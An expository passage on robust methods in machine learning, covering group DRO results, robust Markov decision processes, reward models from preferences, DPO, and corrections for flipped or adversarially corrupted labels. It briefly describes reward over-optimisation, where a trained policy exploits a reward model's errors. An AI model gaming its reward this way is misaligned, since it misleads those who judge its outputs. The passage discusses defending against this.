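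Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 14,100 problems. The table gives pass@8 on mathematics and science tests.

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The relative gains over GRPO, the only baseline in this comparison, average 10.6% for Prompt-GDRO and 10.1% for Rollout-GDRO, or about five to seven percentage points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

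These gains seem more likely to come from a better curriculum than from worst-case protection. Rollout-GDRO gains about as much as Prompt-GDRO, even though its objective is an average over the bands rather than a maximum. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO itself puts more weight on fairly solvable problems than on the hardest ones.

This may be because of how GRPO trains the model. If all four attempts at a problem fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing about the answer from that problem, however large its weight. In the hardest band, pass@8 is below 10%, so if attempts are independent, all four fail about 95% of the time or more, compared with half the time when pass@8 is 75%.

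There is some direct evidence that weak groups benefit. In a small test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. But a good curriculum could also raise the lowest score. Separating the two explanations would require comparing Prompt-GDRO with a schedule that favours half-solved problems without an adversary, which Panaganti and colleagues did not do.

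## How do robust methods apply to reinforcement learning and human preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it faces later. Training can go wrong if the assumed model of the environment is inaccurate. When human judgements supply the reward, training can also go wrong if those judgements are mistaken or come from the wrong people.

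### The robust Bellman equation

The standard model is a Markov decision process. In each state s, an agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value v(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards from state s onwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

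v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

To solve it, a program starts from any guess at v and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The transition probabilities usually come from limited data, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, warns that the best policy can be quite sensitive to errors in them. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked on the same problem at the same time. Both papers replace each set of probabilities with an uncertainty set U(s, a):

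v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′)]

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always gives 7.5. An ordinary planner that uses the midpoint probability, 0.8, takes the risky action because its expected reward is 8. A robust planner assumes the lowest probability, which reduces the expected reward to 7, so it takes the safe action. A 95% confidence interval spans about 0.7 to 0.9 after 60 trials with an 80% success rate. After about 250 trials at the same rate, the lower end reaches 0.75, and with more data both planners take the risky action.

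As with ambiguity sets, if the set contains the true probabilities with 95% probability, the worst-case value is a guarantee at the same level (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Nilim and El Ghaoui built their sets from the KL divergence, so each inner minimum again reduces to a search over one variable and robustness adds little computation. They advise against separate intervals for each probability, which can make policies very conservative. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes Wasserstein balls as another option.

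### What rectangularity costs

The robust Bellman equation is valid only if the adversary's choice for one state-action pair never restricts its choices for any other state-action pair. Iyengar calls this condition rectangularity. It allows the program to solve a small problem for each pair instead of one large problem.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using a traveller who moves between n towns and earns 1 at each visit to the home town. An adversary sets the probability of taking each road, trying to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out, so the adversary can't choose each town's probabilities independently. The traveller's return can fall to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some round trip visits every town exactly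 once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is known to be NP-hard.

Rectangularity can also make the adversary much too strong. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a room that pays 1 and the other to an empty room, and the robot then returns to the start. Its designer does not know which door is which. With γ = 0.9, the best guaranteed return depends on what the adversary may do:

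| The adversary may | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Assign the rooms once | 4.29 |
| Swap the rooms before each choice | 2.37 |
| Choose the room behind each door separately | 0 |

In the first case, the robot tosses a coin once, sees the result and uses the right door from then on. In the second case, past observations are useless, so it must toss a coin every time. In the third case, which the robust Bellman equation above assumes, both doors can lead to empty rooms.

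*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes weaker conditions that researchers introduced to reduce this conservatism. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state but not for each action. Under r-rectangularity, all transitions are mixtures of a few shared factors, and the adversary varies only those factors. Both conditions keep the computation manageable, but neither fully captures the benefit of a policy learning about a fixed environment. Iyengar also cautions that rectangularity is not always appropriate.

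### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response a has a reward r(a) and that a person prefers a to b with probability

g(r(a) − r(b)), where g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A reward model is a network r trained to minimise −log g(r(w) − r(l)), where g is the logistic function, w is the response that the labeller preferred and l is the other. If two responses differ in reward by 2, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-reward one 88% of the time.

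In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model is the policy π. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage. The best policy gives each response a a probability proportional to π_ref(a)e^(r(a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference r(w) − r(l). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the reward model's loss and trains the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

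### Correcting for wrong labels

Labellers can be tired, confused or malicious. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can reduce a model's win rate by 30%.

Suppose each label is reversed with a known probability ε, independently of everything else. Let ℓ be the loss with the label as recorded and ℓ′ the loss with it reversed. We want numbers a and b for which the average of aℓ + bℓ′ over the random flips equals the loss with the true label. The true label's loss receives the factor a with probability 1−ε and b with probability ε, and the reverse holds for the false label's loss. The conditions are therefore

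(1−ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1−ε)b = 0

The solution gives the corrected loss

[(1−ε)ℓ − εℓ′]/(1−2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.125ℓ − 0.125ℓ′. If a model gives the true preference a probability of 0.8, its true loss is 0.223. The corrected loss is 0.050 when the label is right and 1.783 when it is wrong, which averages 0.223 when 10% of labels are wrong.

Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied this correction to DPO in 2024. It is correct on average but makes training noisier as ε grows. At ε = 0.4 the factors are 3 and −2, and at 0.5 the labels contain no information. When each pair appears only once, the negative term also lets the corrected loss fall without limit as the model becomes more certain of the recorded label. A simpler method minimises (1−ε)ℓ + εℓ′, which prevents extreme certainty but biases the model towards indifference.

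R³M, a 2024 method by Alexander Bukharin and colleagues, assumes that a few comparisons are wrong in arbitrary ways. It gives each comparison its own correction δᵢ and minimises

Σᵢ [−log g(hᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|]

where hᵢ is the estimated reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. This resembles the form of Huber's loss in which the statistician may correct each observation at a fixed price per unit. For λ below 1, it caps each comparison's pull at λ. According to Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, the guarantee requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the data, so it does not cover a constant 10% of wrong labels.

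### Errors that depend on the example or on an attacker

Some comparisons are harder to judge than others, so a single ε is unrealistic. Xu, Ye and colleagues give each example its own flip probability εₓ and minimise

−log[(1−εₓ)p + εₓ(1−p)]

where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. They estimate εₓ from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the language model finds them and the gap between their rewards. Training alternates between this estimate and the policy.

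For εₓ = 0.1, the loss never exceeds 2.3. If p = 0.01, the example's weight in the gradient is 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO, so this loss gives distant outliers little weight, much as Tukey's loss does. But the method relies partly on the model's confidence, so it may treat a genuine but unusual preference as an error.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where several agents have their own rewards and an attacker can change any share ε of the comparisons. The method fits the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood, then plans cautiously over all rewards close to the estimate. If the data cover every direction in the space of features, the error is nearly proportional to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it, the error grows as √ε. At ε = 1%, ignoring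 constants, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1. Computing the solution is intractable in both cases, but accepting a weaker kind of equilibrium makes the second much easier.

Flipped preference labels do more damage when the goal is to avoid rare disasters. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that maximises its average return over the worst share α of outcomes while an adversary flips up to C labels. In the paper's bound on the learner's total shortfall, the term for ordinary sampling error scales as 1/√α and the term for the flips as C/α. Compared with α = 100%, setting α = 1% makes these factors 10 and 100 times larger, respectively. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons unlike those it has already seen, because a wrong label does most harm there. Downweighting leverage points in regression serves the same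 purpose.

### When preferences change after training

The people who use a model may want different things from those who labelled its training data. The labels are then correct, and discounting the ones that fit badly would be a mistake. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst average DPO loss over a ball around the training distribution, where each example is a prompt with two responses and a label. The exact problem is too hard for a large language model, so they use two approximations:

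- Wasserstein DPO adds to the ordinary loss the gradient penalty that approximates a small Wasserstein ball.
- KL DPO gives each example a weight proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), where a smaller τ stands for a larger ball.

The theory behind the first approximation assumes a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, which cannot protect against a lasting change in preferences. The second gives far more weight to the examples with the highest loss. With τ = 0.005, a value used in the experiments, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets almost 500 million times the weight. KL DPO therefore also amplifies the effect of wrong labels.

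Xu, Vemuri and colleagues proved that the estimated parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. No one has yet established whether a better rate is possible. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of each response's probability is a linear function of known features, up to a constant for each prompt. It also requires every distribution in the ball to cover all directions of these features. Real language models learn their own features, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

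In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on simulated preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then tested on preferences shifted towards anger. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) performed much worse after the shift, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with either robust method did better than with ordinary DPO on all five measures of quality, three of which were not used in training.

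They also tested larger Llama models on standard benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MUSR).

| Parameters | Method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| 3 billion | Wasserstein DPO | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 billion | KL DPO | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
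| 8 billion | KL DPO | 72 | 24 | 34 |

These gains are large but hard to interpret. The tests measure ability, not changed preferences, and without the models' scores before training, we can't tell whether KL DPO improved their mathematics or ordinary DPO damaged it. All three experiments used preferences from reward models, so they give only indirect evidence about real changes in human opinion.

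If the labellers belong to known groups, a developer can protect the worst-served group instead. In 2024 Shyam Sundar Ramesh and colleagues did this by applying group DRO to the DPO loss. Suppose 80% of people rate response A at 10 and B at 0, the other 20% rate them the other way round, and everyone rates a compromise C at 6. A has the highest average rating, 8, but the worst-group objective favours C, which no group rates below 6. Without C, the worst-group objective can only make the model indifferent between A and B.

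### Pessimism about rewards

A policy trained to maximise an estimated reward tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. This is reward over-optimisation, and past a certain point more training makes the responses worse while their scores keep rising. The robust version considers a set 𝓡 of reward models that all fit the comparisons reasonably well:

max over π of min over r in 𝓡 of (E_π[r] − E_ref[r])

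Suppose three reward models score response A at 9, 9 and 0 points above the reference model's response, and response B at 5, 5 and 5. A has the higher average, 6 against 5, but B has the higher worst-case score, 5 against 0. Subtracting the reference response's score is essential because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Without this step, adding 10 to all of one model's scores could change which model gives the lowest score without changing any preference.

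If the reward is a linear function of features and 𝓡 is a ball of radius b around the estimate θ̂, the worst case has a formula:

θ̂ᵀd − b‖d‖₂

where d is the difference in average features between the policy and the reference. This is the safety margin for an ellipsoid again. Pessimism therefore penalises moving away from familiar responses, as the KL penalty in ordinary training already does. χPO, a 2025 variant of DPO by Audrey Huang and colleagues, adds a chi-squared penalty, which is much harsher on large departures. For a response that has become 100 times as likely, the function φ in the divergence is about 4,900 for chi-squared and 460 for KL.

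Experiments provide some support for pessimism. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models on the same comparisons and used the lowest score. This reduced over-optimisation, as measured by a larger reward model that stood in for human opinion. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because their members often make the same mistakes.

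### Errors that all labellers share

If every labeller prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every reward model that fits the data will have the same preference. Taking the minimum over 𝓡 then does not protect against this error, and reweighting the comparisons cannot correct it because none of them has the correct label.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show how much depends on the majority. Their method gives each labeller k a trust value αₖ and models the probability of preferring a to b as

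g(αₖ(r(a) − r(b)))

A negative trust value αₖ reverses the labels of a labeller who is consistently wrong, which recovers information that filtering would discard. But reversing the signs of all the rewards and all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine which version is right. The method relies on most labellers being reliable, and in simulations where they were, it found the right version about 99% of the time. If seven labellers in ten share an error, the method will tend to reverse the labels of the other three.

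More labellers do not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues study learning from M sources of preferences over K rounds, where ω is the most that any source's preference probabilities can differ from the ideal ones, added up over all rounds. They prove that the learner's total shortfall can be at least of the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. Over 10,000 rounds, going from one source to 100 lowers √(K/M) from 100 to 10. But if each source is off by half a percentage point in every round, ω is 50, and adding sources with the same error does not reduce it.
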